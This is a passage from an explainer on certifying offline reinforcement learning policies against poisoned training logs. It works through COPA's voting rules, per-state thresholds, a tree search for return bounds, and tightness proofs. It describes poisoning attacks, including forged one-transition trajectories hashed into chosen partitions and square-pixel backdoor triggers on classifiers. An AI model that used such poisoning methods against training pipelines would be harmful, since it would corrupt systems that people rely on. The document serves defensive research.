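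A simpler method would extend PARL's formula and assume that every corrupted subpolicy shrinks the margin by the full $2w$. The threshold would then be $\delta$ divided by $2w$, rounded down, for the closest rival action. Wu and colleagues show with an example that this can be too pessimistic. Three subpolicies vote over a window of five states, and each chooses action 1 at the first four states and action 2 at the last. The totals are 12 and 3, so the margin is 9. The simpler method assumes that one corrupted subpolicy can shrink the margin by 10, so it gives a threshold of 0. But each subpolicy can shrink the margin by only $4 - 1 + 5 = 8$, because one of its five votes is already for action 2. At worst, one corrupted subpolicy leaves the totals at 8 and 7, so action 1 still wins, and Theorem 1 gives a threshold of 1. Wu and colleagues also prove that no valid method using the same votes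 could improve on Theorem 1, or on PARL's formula.

A longer window can raise the threshold by including states where the margin was wider than it is now, but not just by including more votes. If the subpolicies vote the same way at all $w$ states, the margin is $w$ times as large, but each poisoned subpolicy can also change it by $w$ times as much, so the threshold stays the same.

### A unanimous vote to brake

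In the example with three subpolicies, all three choose action 2 at the current state, but TPARL takes action 1. Wu and colleagues use the example only to compare the two bounds, though it also shows a danger of pooling votes, which is that the pooled vote can override a unanimous choice at the current state.

Suppose 50 subpolicies all vote to hold speed until a pedestrian steps out, and all vote to brake from that time step on. TPARL uses a window of five states, and braking wins ties. The table gives the vote totals in the window and the resulting thresholds.

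| Step | Votes to hold speed | Votes to brake | TPARL action and threshold | PARL action and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pedestrian appears | 250 | 0 | Hold speed, 24 | Hold speed, 24 |
| First step with pedestrian | 200 | 50 | Hold speed, 18 | Brake, 25 |
| Second | 150 | 100 | Hold speed, 8 | Brake, 25 |
| Third | 100 | 150 | Brake, 8 | Brake, 25 |
| Fourth | 50 | 200 | Brake, 18 | Brake, 25 |
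| Fifth | 0 | 250 | Brake, 25 | Brake, 25 |

At the first step with the pedestrian in view, TPARL holds speed even though every subpolicy votes to brake, and the certificate guarantees that an attack of size 18 could not change this. Each subpolicy can shrink the margin of 150 by $4 - 1 + 5 = 8$, so 18 of them can shrink it by at most 144. The guarantee is correct, but holding speed is the wrong action, and the car starts braking two steps late even without poisoning.

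Results from Highway suggest that this delay lowers the return. For the same 50 DQN subpolicies, TPARL with a window of four states changed its action at about 26% of steps, less than half as often as PARL, and its return on clean data was also less than half of PARL's. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower return to the window limiting changes of action. The comparison can't prove this, since the two rules also lead the car into different states, but the explanation fits how TPARL works.

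### DPARL: choosing the window at each step

A fixed window requires some prior knowledge of the task, and one length may not suit every state. DPARL instead considers every window length from 1 up to a maximum $W_{\max}$. For each length $W$ it finds the leading action and the runner-up, and divides the margin between them by $W$:

$$\Delta^W = \frac{N^W_{a_1} - N^W_{a_2}}{W}.$$

Here $N^W_a$ is the number of votes for $a$ over the last $W$ states, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the leading action and the runner-up in that window. DPARL picks the window length $W'$ with the largest average margin and takes the leading action in that window. Without the division, it would tend to favor long windows, which contain more votes. Apart from ties, half the average margin is also the simpler bound described above for TPARL, so DPARL in effect picks the window with the highest such bound. With the maximum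 length set to 5, DPARL chose windows averaging about 2.0 to 2.8 states in Wu and colleagues' experiments, depending on the environment, the training algorithm and the number of partitions.

Choosing the window by vote gives the attacker a second way to change the action. As under TPARL, an attack can change which action leads in the window $W'$. It can also leave $W'$ alone and make another window, with a different leading action, have the largest average margin, so that DPARL switches to that window and takes its action.

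Theorem 3 of *COPA* calculates how large an attack of each type would have to be to change the action and takes the smaller result. For attacks within the window $W'$, it uses Theorem 1 with $W'$ as the window length.

For attacks that switch the window, consider another length $W^*$ and an action $a'$ that the attacker wants to win there. The average margin of $a'$ in $W^*$ has to catch up with the average margin of $a$ in $W'$. Multiplying both averages by $W^* W'$ removes the fractions, and the distance between them before the attack is

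$$G = W^*\big(N^{W'}_{a} - N^{W'}_{a''}\big) - W'\big(N^{W^*}_{a'} - N^{W^*}_{a^\#}\big).$$

In the original window, the attacker raises the vote count of action $a''$ relative to that of $a$. The action $a^\#$ is the one with the most votes, other than $a'$, in the new window before the attack.

Each corrupted subpolicy can reduce $G$ by some largest amount $g_i$, which depends on how it votes now. A vote at a recent state may count in both windows, so changing it can help $a'$ in one and hurt $a$ in the other. As in Theorem 1, the calculation sorts these amounts and adds up the largest. The number of corrupted subpolicies that the action can withstand is

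$$L = \max\left\{ p : \sum_{i=1}^{p} g^{(i)} < G + \mathbf{1}[a' > a] \right\},$$

where the last term is 1 if $a'$ loses ties against $a$. The theorem computes $L$ for every alternative window, every $a'$ and every $a''$. DPARL's threshold is the smallest of these values, or the threshold within $W'$ if that is smaller still.

(The printed formula for $g_i$ runs one step past the end of each window. The example below uses the exact lengths, which match the definition of the vote.)

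Checking every window and every pair of actions takes more computation than TPARL's certificate. The time grows with the square of both the number of actions and $W_{\max}$, but is manageable for a game with three or four actions and a maximum window of 5. The result is valid but may be lower than necessary, partly because $a^\#$ is the strongest opponent before the attack and a different action may be stronger after it.

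### Six subpolicies under three rules

Wu and colleagues compare the rules on an example with six subpolicies, here called A to F, and two actions. Action 1 wins ties. The table shows how each subpolicy votes at eight successive states, and the policy has to act at $s_7$.

| Subpolicy | $s_0$ to $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ | $s_5$ and $s_6$ | $s_7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
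| D and E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The subpolicies agree almost completely up to $s_6$ and split evenly at $s_7$, which makes $s_7$ a bottleneck state. All three rules take action 1 there, with different thresholds.

PARL counts three votes for each action at $s_7$, and action 1 wins the tie. The margin is 0, so the threshold is 0. Corrupting subpolicy A alone would leave action 1 with two votes and the other action with four.

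**TPARL** with a window of seven states counts the votes from $s_1$ to $s_7$, which are 36 for action 1 and 6 for action 2, a margin of 30. Subpolicies A, B and C can each reduce the margin by $7 - 0 + 7 = 14$, D and E by $6 - 1 + 7 = 12$, and F by $3 - 4 + 7 = 6$. The threshold is 2 because the two largest reductions total 28, which is less than 30, while adding a third brings the total to 42. If A and B are corrupted and cast all their votes for action 2, action 1 still wins by 22 votes to 20.

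**DPARL** with a maximum window of eight states first compares the average margins:

| Window length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin for action 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| Average margin | 0 | 2 | 2.67 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4 | 4.29 | 4.5 |

It picks the window of eight, where action 1 leads by 42 votes to 6, a margin of 36. Corrupting A, B or C can shrink that margin by 16 each, D or E by 14 each, and F by 8. The two largest reductions total 32, which is less than the margin, but adding a third brings the total to 48, so within this window action 1 can withstand two corrupted subpolicies.

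Switching DPARL to a window of one state takes fewer corrupted subpolicies. The margin in that window is 0, so $G = 1 \times 36 - 8 \times 0 = 36$. If the attacker corrupts A, the margin at $s_7$ moves by 2 in favor of action 2. This change is multiplied by eight, which reduces $G$ by 16. The margin in the window of eight also falls by 16, which is multiplied by one and reduces $G$ by another 16. Corrupting A can therefore reduce $G$ by 32 in total, as can corrupting B or C. D, E and F already vote for action 2 at $s_7$, so they can reduce $G$ only through their earlier votes, by 14, 14 and 8. One reduction of 32 is less than 36, but two total 64, so $L$ is 1. No other window gives a lower value, so DPARL's threshold is 1.

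An attack that makes subpolicies A and B choose action 2 everywhere confirms this. Action 1 still leads in the window of eight by 26 votes to 22, but its average margin drops to 0.5. At $s_7$ alone, action 2 leads by 5 votes to 1, an average margin of 4, so DPARL switches to the window of one and takes action 2.

Pooling raises the threshold from 0 to 2 in this example, but only to 1 if the rule sets its own window. The example suits pooling well because it has a steady run of agreement before the split.

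At the first step with the pedestrian in view, all 50 subpolicies vote to brake, and DPARL with a maximum window of five avoids TPARL's mistake. Braking leads by 50 votes at the current state, while holding speed leads by an average of 30 over five states, so DPARL uses the current state alone and brakes immediately. But its threshold is only 8, compared with PARL's 25 for the same action at the same state, because an attacker only has to weaken the current vote until the older votes outweigh it. If nine corrupted subpolicies voted to hold speed, braking would lead the current vote by 41 to 9, a margin of 32. Holding speed would lead by 209 to 41 over five states, an average margin of 33.6, so DPARL would switch to the longer window and hold speed.

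Wu and colleagues suspect this weakness is one reason DPARL sometimes had lower return bounds than TPARL in their experiments. Liu and colleagues later certified action stability too, in a framework that, unlike these voting rules, isn't limited to discrete actions.

### What one threshold leaves open

PARL's threshold at a state does not depend on how the policy reached that state, because PARL counts only the current votes. TPARL and DPARL count votes over a window of recent states, so their thresholds depend on the sequence of states. A car that brakes for several steps before a crossing has different votes in its window from one that arrives at full speed, so it may take a different action at the crossing, with a different threshold.

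Under all three rules, the guarantee covers only what the poisoned policy would do if it faced those states. An attack too small to change the action at the crossing might still change a turn two streets earlier, so that the policy never reaches the crossing.

The attacker also doesn't have to divide the poisoning among the steps of an episode. A corrupted subpolicy votes at every step, so an attack of size 8 threatens every action whose threshold is below 8. An attack no larger than the episode's smallest threshold can't change any action in the episode.

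In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, the poisoned policy therefore repeats the clean episode step for step. This is true of TPARL and DPARL as well, since the states in their windows are the same too. The guarantee for the whole episode, and so for its return, covers attacks up to size

$$\min_{0 \le t < H} \overline{K}_t.$$

One weak step can make this number very small. Suppose an episode has 30 steps, 29 with a threshold of 20 and one with a threshold of 1. The average threshold is 19.4, and 97% of the steps can withstand an attack of size 20, but the guarantee for the whole episode covers only an attack of size 1. Wu and colleagues report the average for their experiments, but it doesn't reveal the weak step. They also report the share of steps that reach each threshold. In this example, that share would be 100% at size 1 and 97% at size 2, so readers can work out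 the smallest threshold. Neither measure shows where in the episode the weak step occurs.

The possible loss depends heavily on where the weak step falls. If it is the last step, an attack of size 20 can change only that action, and the loss is limited to that action's effect. If it is the first, the attack may send the car down a different road, where none of the 29 thresholds of 20 is guaranteed to apply.

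In a random environment, two runs of the same policy can visit different states. The guarantee given by the smallest threshold along one run therefore holds only if all chance events, such as traffic and weather, turn out the same way. Extending it to other outcomes would require thresholds at the states those outcomes lead to.

Kumar and colleagues similarly criticize certificates against tampered observations, arguing that if the guarantee fails at even one step, the resulting certificate for the total reward becomes either empty or impractical to compute. They instead certify the total reward directly and let some individual actions change. Doing the same for poisoned training data requires following the episode into the states that a changed action could lead to.

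## Certifying a lower bound on return

Thresholds don't show where a changed action would lead, so a bound on the return computed from thresholds alone has to use the lowest possible reward from the first weak step onward. In a 30-step episode with rewards between 0 and 1, the guaranteed return would be at most 2 if the third step were weak.

Wu and colleagues get a better bound by working out which actions an attacker could cause at each state, then running those actions in the environment to find out where they lead.

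### Which actions an attacker could cause

For a given state (or recent sequence of states) and a poisoning size $K$, a possible action set contains every action the aggregated policy could take there after an attack of size $K$ or less. It may also contain actions that no such attack could cause. The set of all actions always qualifies, but it is useless. If $K$ is no greater than the threshold at a state, the set needs to contain only the clean policy's action.

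Theorem 4 gives the set for PARL, and its derivation is a matter of counting votes. Suppose an attacker wants action $a$ to win. The attacker's best plan is to make all $K$ corrupted subpolicies vote for $a$, which brings its total to at most $n_a(s) + K$. Every rival $a'$ must then finish at or below that total, or one vote lower if $a'$ wins ties against $a$. A rival that starts above this level has to lose

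$$n_{a'}(s) - n_a(s) - K + \mathbf{1}[a' < a]$$

votes, and a rival already at or below it doesn't have to lose any. Since the attacker can take votes from only $K$ subpolicies, the losses of all the rivals together must not exceed $K$:

$$A(K) = \left\{ a : \sum_{a'} \max\big\{ n_{a'}(s) - n_a(s) - K + \mathbf{1}[a' < a],\, 0 \big\} \le K \right\}.$$

Wu and colleagues illustrate the formula with 20 subpolicies that give 10 votes to action 1, 9 to action 2 and 1 to action 3. Ties go to the lower-numbered action. With a poisoning size of 5, action 3 can reach 6 votes, so it wins only if actions 1 and 2 each drop to 5. Action 1 would have to lose five votes and action 2 four, but the attacker can change only five votes in total, so action 3 is not in the set.

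A simpler test that extended the threshold formula by comparing action 3 only with the leader would wrongly admit action 3. Five corrupted subpolicies could switch from action 1 to action 3, leaving action 1 with 5 votes and action 3 with 6, but action 2 would still have 9 and win. If action 3 meant accelerating at a crossing, the calculation would then include a collision that no attack of size 5 could cause.

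| $K$ | Votes action 3 can reach | Votes action 1 must lose | Votes action 2 must lose | Is action 3 possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | No, 9 is more than 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | No, 7 is more than 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | 2 | Yes, 5 is less than 7 |

Action 2 is much easier for an attacker to cause and enters the set at a poisoning size of 1. With only two actions, the simple test and Theorem 4 always agree, because each action has only one other vote count to overtake.

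TPARL computes the set from the same quantities as its threshold. For each action $a$ and each rival action, it calculates how far each subpolicy could shift the vote from the rival to $a$ over the window. The set includes $a$ if, for every rival, the $K$ largest shifts together are enough for $a$ to overtake that rival.

The weakness is that each comparison may assume different subpolicies are corrupted, and the same corrupted votes may be counted twice. With a window of one state, TPARL is the same voting rule as PARL, yet the TPARL test admits action 3 in the example above at a poisoning size of 5. Finding the smallest valid set for TPARL is NP-complete, so Wu and colleagues use a set that may be larger than necessary.

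DPARL's set combines three groups of actions. The first is just the clean policy's action. The second contains every action that passes TPARL's test in the window DPARL originally chose, and the third contains those that could win if the attack made DPARL switch to another window. (The printed condition for the third group is slightly too cautious. In the earlier example with six subpolicies, DPARL's threshold is 1, but its set already contains action 2 at a poisoning size of 1. This can lower the return bound but can't make it invalid.)

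### Searching the tree of episodes

The search algorithm, COPA-SEARCH, builds a tree of episodes. Each node is a state and the history that led to it, and each branch is an action that an attack could cause. Wu and colleagues adapted the algorithm from *CROP* (2021), which some of the same researchers developed to certify a policy against tampering with its observations while it runs.

1. Set $K$ to 0 and run the clean policy from the starting state. Its return is the bound for $K = 0$.
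2. At each state reached, compute the possible action set for the current $K$. Put the branches for actions outside the set into a queue, each labeled with the poisoning size that would admit it.
3. Raise $K$ to the smallest size in the queue and follow every branch it admits. At each new state, compute the set for the new $K$ and follow every action in it, until all these episodes have ended.
4. Take the lowest return among the tree's leaves, which are the ends of complete episodes. This is the bound for the new $K$, and it stays the same until the next size in the queue.
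5. Return to step 3, and stop when the queue is empty or $K$ reaches a limit set in advance.

Entries leave the priority queue in order of poisoning size, smallest first. Each entry also stores the return earned before the branch, so the search can continue from there without adding up the earlier rewards again. The search can also skip values of $K$ at which no set changes.

The bound is valid because the tree contains every episode that an attack of size $K$ could produce. The poisoned policy starts at the root, and its first action is in the possible action set there. In a deterministic environment, that action leads to exactly one state, which is in the tree. The same holds at every later state, so the episode follows a path to a leaf, and its return can't be lower than the lowest return among the leaves.

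### A delivery van at four junctions

Suppose a van makes up to three turns. At each junction, 50 subpolicies vote under PARL, and left wins ties. The table gives the votes, the rewards, and the poisoning size at which turning right becomes possible.

| Junction | How the van gets there | Votes (left, right) | Reward for left | Reward for right | Right possible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Start | 40, 10 | 10 | 5, and the episode ends | $K = 16$ |
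| Bridge | Left at the depot | 28, 22 | 10 | 4 | $K = 4$ |
| Market | Left at the bridge | 45, 5 | 10 | 1 | $K = 21$ |
| Tunnel | Right at the bridge | 27, 23 | 8 | 0 | $K = 3$ |

The clean policy turns left three times, passing the depot, the bridge and the market, and earns 30. The search adds the three right turns the policy did not take to the queue, with sizes 4, 16 and 21. The search has not reached the tunnel yet.

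At $K = 4$, the van may turn right at the bridge. If it does, it reaches the tunnel with a return of 14 so far. The vote there is so close that both turns are already possible, so the search follows both. They give total returns of 22 and 14, so the bound falls from 30 to 14.

At $K = 16$, a right turn at the depot ends the episode with a return of 5, which becomes the new bound. At $K = 21$, a right turn at the market becomes possible, but by then the van has earned 20. Because no reward is negative, this branch cannot end below 5, and the search drops it.

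The bound is therefore 30 for attacks of size 3 or less, 14 for sizes 4 to 15, and 5 for size 16 or more. The votes at the tunnel affect the bound even though the clean policy never goes there. If all 50 subpolicies had voted left at the tunnel, the bound for sizes 4 to 15 would have been 22.

(The order of steps matters too. The printed pseudocode records the bound for each poisoning size before following the newly admitted branch, which in this example would give 30 at $K = 4$. Wu and colleagues' description in the main text has the correct order.)

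### Pruning and the cost of the search

Dropping the branch at the market is an example of pruning, which means abandoning a branch once its return so far is at least as high as the lowest complete return already found. This is safe only if later rewards can't be negative. A driving task with a large penalty for collisions doesn't meet this condition, since a late collision can wipe out everything the car has earned. A developer could prune a branch there only after allowing for the worst rewards that might follow.

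Wu and colleagues give the running time as

$$O\big(H\,|S|\,(\log |S| + |\mathcal{A}|\,T)\big),$$

where $H$ is the length of the episode, $|S|$ is the number of states explored, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $T$ is the time to certify one state. The logarithm reflects the cost of keeping the queue sorted.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of explored states. If two actions are possible at each of 30 steps, the tree has $2^{30}$ leaves, about a billion. With three actions it has about 200 trillion. If each path has only five steps at which two actions are possible, the tree has 32 leaves. Small poisoning sizes therefore tend to take little computation to certify, but the amount can rise steeply as $K$ grows. Wu and colleagues shortened the Atari episodes to keep the computation manageable.

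If the search runs out of time at, say, $K = 9$, the bounds for sizes up to 8 still hold. In some environments, the search can also reuse work. Under PARL, two paths that reach the same state at the same time step have the same possible futures, so one search from there can serve both. For TPARL and DPARL, the recent states must also match. Even so, the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Wu and colleagues suggest that exploring all possible states may be unavoidable for a worst-case guarantee that assumes nothing about the environment.

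### The need for a simulator

The tree has one branch per action, so the actions must be discrete. A policy that outputs a steering angle has infinitely many actions, so the search could handle it only if the developer limited the policy to a fixed list of angles.

The search also assumes a fixed starting state and a deterministic environment. If there are only a few possible starting states with known probabilities, a developer can easily search from each one and average the bounds. Random transitions are a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues object that the certificate applies only to specific, repeatable trajectories and does not guarantee the policy's performance in general.

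After the search follows the left turn at the tunnel to the end of the episode, it must also return to the tunnel and try the right turn. This requires a simulator that can either save and restore its state or restart and repeat the same actions to get back to the same place. Neither is possible on a real road, where it would also be too dangerous to test what happens when a car accelerates toward a pedestrian.

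This requirement makes the return bound unavailable in many of the settings where offline training is most attractive, because developers often choose offline training when they can't safely experiment. A developer with an accurate simulator could consider training the policy in it, which would avoid the untrusted log, though there may still be reasons to use a log, such as the computing time that online training takes. Certifying action stability needs only the subpolicies' votes, so it doesn't require a simulator.

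If a developer without a simulator learns one from the log, an attacker who poisons the log could also poison the simulator, for instance by forging trajectories in which cars pass safely through pedestrians. The search would then compute a bound for the forged world rather than the real one. Even without poisoning, a learned simulator is only an approximation, and one wrong transition near the root of the tree can send the search into the wrong states for the rest of the episode.

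### Extending the search to random environments

Wu and colleagues propose an extension for environments with random transitions. The search would take an action many times from the same state, rather than once, and follow every next state that occurs with high probability. The resulting bound would be probabilistic rather than guaranteed.

They expect this extension to be convenient, but they describe it in a paragraph and do not test it. Liu and colleagues also wanted guarantees for random environments, but they call the search's restriction to deterministic environments intrinsic and bound the expected return through randomized training instead.

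The extension may be difficult. To have a 99% chance of seeing an outcome with a 1% probability, the search must try every possible action 459 times at every state in the tree. If the sampled next states cover 99% of the probability at each step, only about 74% of 30-step episodes would stay inside the tree, and the bound would not apply to the rest. If states include continuous quantities such as speed, nearly every sample may be a new state, which makes the tree far larger.

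Taking the minimum over all leaves would also be very pessimistic, because it assumes both the worst attack and the worst random outcomes. A search could instead average over the random outcomes and take the minimum only over the actions. This would fit the definition of return as an average, but it would require reliable probability estimates and would still have to account for outcomes the sampling missed.

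### Using the bound before and after an attack

Before an attack, a developer can use the bound to work out how much damage to plan for. Suppose the van's operator has audited the log and computed the bounds above, and outsiders can only add trajectories. The operator could accept three before the next audit without risking the return of 30, but accepting 15 could lower the return to 14. The operator could also compare the bounds for different voting rules or numbers of partitions before choosing a policy to deploy.

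The poisoning size includes every difference between the audited log and the later one, even honest additions. Under PARL with 50 subpolicies, every action is possible at every state once $K$ reaches 26, so the bound falls to the lowest return any sequence of actions could earn. If the van's fleet adds 500 honest trajectories a week, the old bound becomes uninformative within a day. The bound therefore works best for a stored log that should not change, or one that receives few additions between audits. After a larger update, the operator would have to audit the new data, retrain and search again.

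A developer who has already trained a policy on a suspect log can check the policy more directly by running it in the simulator that the bound requires. In a deterministic environment, a single run gives the policy's exact return without any assumption about the poisoning size.

The run can't show how much an attack has lowered the return, because the clean policy's return is unknown. A tree computed from the suspect log could bound the loss, although Wu and colleagues don't use it that way. If the log is within poisoning size $K$ of the clean one, the clean policy's episode is a path in the tree, so its return can't be higher than the highest leaf. Suppose the log behind the van's table were the suspect one, with at most four changes. The highest leaf at $K = 4$ is 30, which is also the deployed policy's return, so poisoning can't have lowered it. This use of the tree would need a search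 without the pruning rule above, because that rule keeps only the branches that might lower the minimum.

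## How tight the certificates are

A certificate is tight if no valid certificate using the same information could improve on it. Wu and colleagues describe several of their results as tight, but this still leaves room for improvement. A threshold that is the best possible for an artificial learner can be far too low for a real one. A calculation that is exact at every state can still give too low a bound for the whole episode. Even when a certificate is exact for one voting rule, a different defense might tolerate more poisoning.

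### How much one forged trajectory can do

To prove PARL's threshold tight, Wu and colleagues construct a case in which a single forged trajectory really can make a subpolicy vote for any action, as the threshold assumes. Take the earlier vote of 30 to brake, 16 to hold speed and 4 to accelerate, where braking wins ties and the threshold is 7. The attack goes as follows:

1. Pick eight subpolicies that vote to brake, one more than the threshold.
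2. For each, write a trajectory with a single transition. Its state is the one in question, its action is to hold speed, and its reward is enormous.
3. Adjust the next state, which has no other purpose, until the trajectory hashes to that subpolicy's partition.
4. Train with an algorithm that looks up the nearest recorded state and takes the action with the highest recorded reward there.

All eight subpolicies switch, and holding speed wins. So a formula that uses only the vote counts and must hold for every learner can't give a threshold above 7. Because the attack only inserts trajectories, ruling out deletions would not raise the threshold. The proof for TPARL is similar, except that each forged trajectory has one transition for every state in the window.

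The learner in step 4 is little more than a lookup table. A neural network trained by DQN is harder to control with one forged step. A huge reward could still distort its estimates, though, unless the developer clips rewards to a fixed range.

A certificate could guarantee a higher threshold if it used a proven fact about the learner. For example, if changing any subpolicy's vote took at least two forged trajectories, an attack of size 15 could change at most seven votes, and the threshold in the example would rise from 7 to 15. But this would require a proof about how the network trains, which partitioning is meant to avoid.

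Experiments with classifiers suggest that the slack can be large. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested partition voting on 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. They pasted a black square onto some training images and relabeled them as one target class. An attack succeeds on a test image if adding the square makes the model choose the target class.

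| Size of square (pixels) | Poisoned images | Success against one model | Success against 16 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 32 | 70.27% | 22.51% |
| 16 × 16 | 128 | 95.04% | 83.50% |
| 16 × 16 | 384 | 98.27% | 97.25% |
| 1 × 1 | 1,281 | 67.36% | 0.35% |
| 1 × 1 | 3,843 | 80.89% | 2.13% |

With 16 voters, no threshold can exceed 8, and each poisoned image counts as 2 because it replaces an original, so the certificate can cover at most 4 poisoned images. Yet the vote almost completely withstood 1,281 images with the one-pixel square. Wang and Feizi explain that it may take more than one poisoned image to change a model's prediction. They also found that an attack tends to work less well on a smaller training set with the same percentage of poison, and each voter trains on roughly such a set.

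With the larger square, 384 poisoned images defeated the vote almost as often as they defeated the single model, so the slack depends heavily on the attack. Wang and Feizi also chose the poisoned images at random, and an attacker who designed each one to change a particular voter might need far fewer. These results therefore don't justify assuming a higher threshold.

### What is exact at a single state

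If one forged trajectory gives an attacker full control of a subpolicy, the certificates at a single state depend only on the votes. The voting rule determines how close these certificates are to the best possible ones.

| Voting rule | Threshold | Possible action set |
|---|---|---|
| PARL | Tight | Tight |
| TPARL | Tight | Finding the smallest set is NP-complete |
| DPARL | Not tight | Open problem |

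For every action in PARL's set, Wu and colleagues use the same kind of lookup learner to construct an attack of size $K$ or less that makes the policy choose that action. Therefore, no smaller set would be valid for all learners.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can compute a tight certificate for DPARL in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The existing threshold is loose partly because its calculation counts an attack as successful once a window with a different leading action overtakes the original window. But a third window in which the original action still leads may be ahead of both, and then the policy's action wouldn't change. Wu and colleagues suspect that loose action sets are another reason DPARL's return bounds are sometimes lower than TPARL's.

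TPARL's threshold is easy to compute exactly, but its smallest possible action set is not. Finding the threshold only requires considering one rival at a time, since any rival that overtakes the leader changes the action. To make a particular action win, however, an attacker has to put it ahead of every rival using the same corrupted subpolicies. Under PARL, each subpolicy casts one vote, so corrupting it takes a vote from only one rival, but under TPARL it may have voted for several rivals over the window. The attacker then needs a combination of subpolicies that weakens every rival enough.

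Wu and colleagues prove that this is hard by showing that it includes set cover, a standard NP-complete problem. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would make them all solvable in polynomial time. Set cover asks whether $K$ sets from a collection can together contain every element. For example, the elements could be 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, and $K$ could be 2.

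The proof turns this into a TPARL vote over a window of 12 states. Each element has its own action, and there is also a target action $b$, which starts with no votes and loses ties to the elements' actions. One subpolicy represents each set and votes at least once for every element in it. Other subpolicies add votes until each element's action has exactly 24. (Some filler actions use up the remaining votes.)

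If the attacker corrupts two subpolicies, $b$ gets at most $2 \times 12 = 24$ votes, which only ties with an action that has kept all 24 of its votes. $b$ wins if every element's action has lost at least one vote. Corrupting the subpolicies for {1, 2} and {3, 4} achieves this, because those sets cover all four elements. Corrupting {1, 2} and {2, 3} leaves element 4's action with all 24 votes, and that action wins the tie. Each of the added subpolicies votes for only one element, so the attacker does at least as well by corrupting a set that contains that element. Deciding whether $b$ can win therefore answers the set cover question.

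Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of TPARL's robustness, because an attacker who wants a specific action faces the same hard problem. But this protection is limited, since NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and an attacker doesn't need to solve every case.

The construction also needs many actions, 41 in this small example. With only three, an exact calculation is feasible, although *COPA* doesn't include one. To force the car to accelerate, an attacker would make every corrupted subpolicy vote for that action throughout the window. Whether this succeeds depends only on how many subpolicies the attacker corrupts and how many votes they had cast for braking and for holding speed. With 50 subpolicies and a window of four states, each of those two vote totals is between 0 and 200. A program could go through the subpolicies one by one and record which of the roughly two million combinations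 are possible. This would give the smallest valid set for that state.

### One attack for the whole episode

The summary table in *COPA* lists PARL's return bound as tight, but the theorem it cites covers only the set of possible actions at a single state. For each action in that set, some attack of size $K$ causes that action at that state. It doesn't follow that one attack can cause a whole sequence of such actions.

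An attack corrupts the same subpolicies for the whole episode. COPA-SEARCH does not enforce this restriction, so it may combine an action that requires corrupting one subpolicy with a later action that requires corrupting another.

A small example, not taken from *COPA*, shows the effect. Three subpolicies vote at each of three successive states, and the chosen actions don't affect which states come next. Action $a$ earns a reward of 1 and action $b$ earns 0.

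| State | Subpolicy 1 | Subpolicy 2 | Subpolicy 3 | PARL's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $a$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ |
| Second | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| Third | $b$ | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ |

The clean return is 3. With $K = 1$, an attacker can change the action at any one of the states by corrupting a subpolicy that votes for $a$ there. All three possible action sets therefore contain $b$, so the search follows the path where the policy always chooses $b$, which gives a certified bound of 0.

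No attack of size 1 can produce that path, because each subpolicy already votes for $b$ at one of the states and corrupting it changes nothing there:

| Corrupted subpolicy | Actions after the attack | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $b$, $b$, $a$ | 1 |
| 2 | $b$, $a$, $b$ | 1 |
| 3 | $a$, $b$, $b$ | 1 |

The true worst case is 1. The search's bound is valid but not tight, even for a learner that one forged trajectory controls completely.

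The gap can be much wider. Suppose there are 51 subpolicies, and every state has 30 votes for $a$ and 21 for $b$. Five corrupted subpolicies can change the action at a state only if all five voted for $a$ there, which makes the vote 25 to 26. The search therefore counts $b$ as possible at every state, and its bound is again 0. But if every group of 30 subpolicies formed the majority equally often, any given five would all vote for $a$ at only about 6% of states, and the policy would keep about 94% of its return.

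The bound is exact in the opposite case, where the same 30 subpolicies vote for $a$ at every state, because any five of them can then change every action. Real subpolicies probably fall between the two cases. If most of the disagreement comes from a few badly trained subpolicies that are always in the minority, the search's bound will be closer to exact.

The same issue arises with classifiers. If the three states were three test images, separate certificates would guarantee none of the labels at $K = 1$, although no single attack could change all three. A collective certificate bounds how many predictions in a set one attack could change, so here it would guarantee that at least one label stays the same. Wang and Feizi mention Hash Bagging (Chen et al., 2022) as an attempt to improve collective robustness. It applies to partition voting and to bagging, in which each model trains on its own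 random sample of the data.

A collective certificate for a policy would be harder to compute, because a changed action can lead to states with different votes. One approach would be to record, for each path in the search tree, which groups of $K$ subpolicies could have caused all its actions so far. In the example, choosing $b$ at the first two states is possible only if subpolicy 1 is corrupted, so the search could drop $b$ at the third. Checking every group would be slow, since there are about 2.3 million groups of five among 51 subpolicies. But the search wouldn't have to find every impossible path, because dropping any of them keeps the bound valid and may raise it.

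### How much poison any defense could tolerate

Even if its certificates were computed exactly, partition voting might tolerate far less poison than some other method could. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defense can tolerate. Suppose that even the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict the right label for a given input. The conjecture is that no defense trained on $N$ examples can stay accurate on that input once the number of poisoned examples exceeds some constant multiple of $N/n$.

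Intuitively, if one example in every $n$ is poisoned, a sample large enough to learn from will contain about one poisoned example on average. In the formal version, the attacker knows the true distribution of the data and can insert and remove examples. The attack succeeds if it reduces the chance of a correct prediction to that of a random guess. The definition excludes learners that ignore their data.

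Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in several simplified settings, but it remains unproven for learning problems in general. In one setting, there are $m$ unrelated inputs, and the learner can only memorize the label of each. It needs on the order of $m$ random examples to have a good chance of seeing a particular input. In a training set of size $N$, that input appears about $N/m$ times, so changing about that many examples is enough to hide its label. They also prove the conjecture for classes that follow normal distributions with equal spread in every direction.

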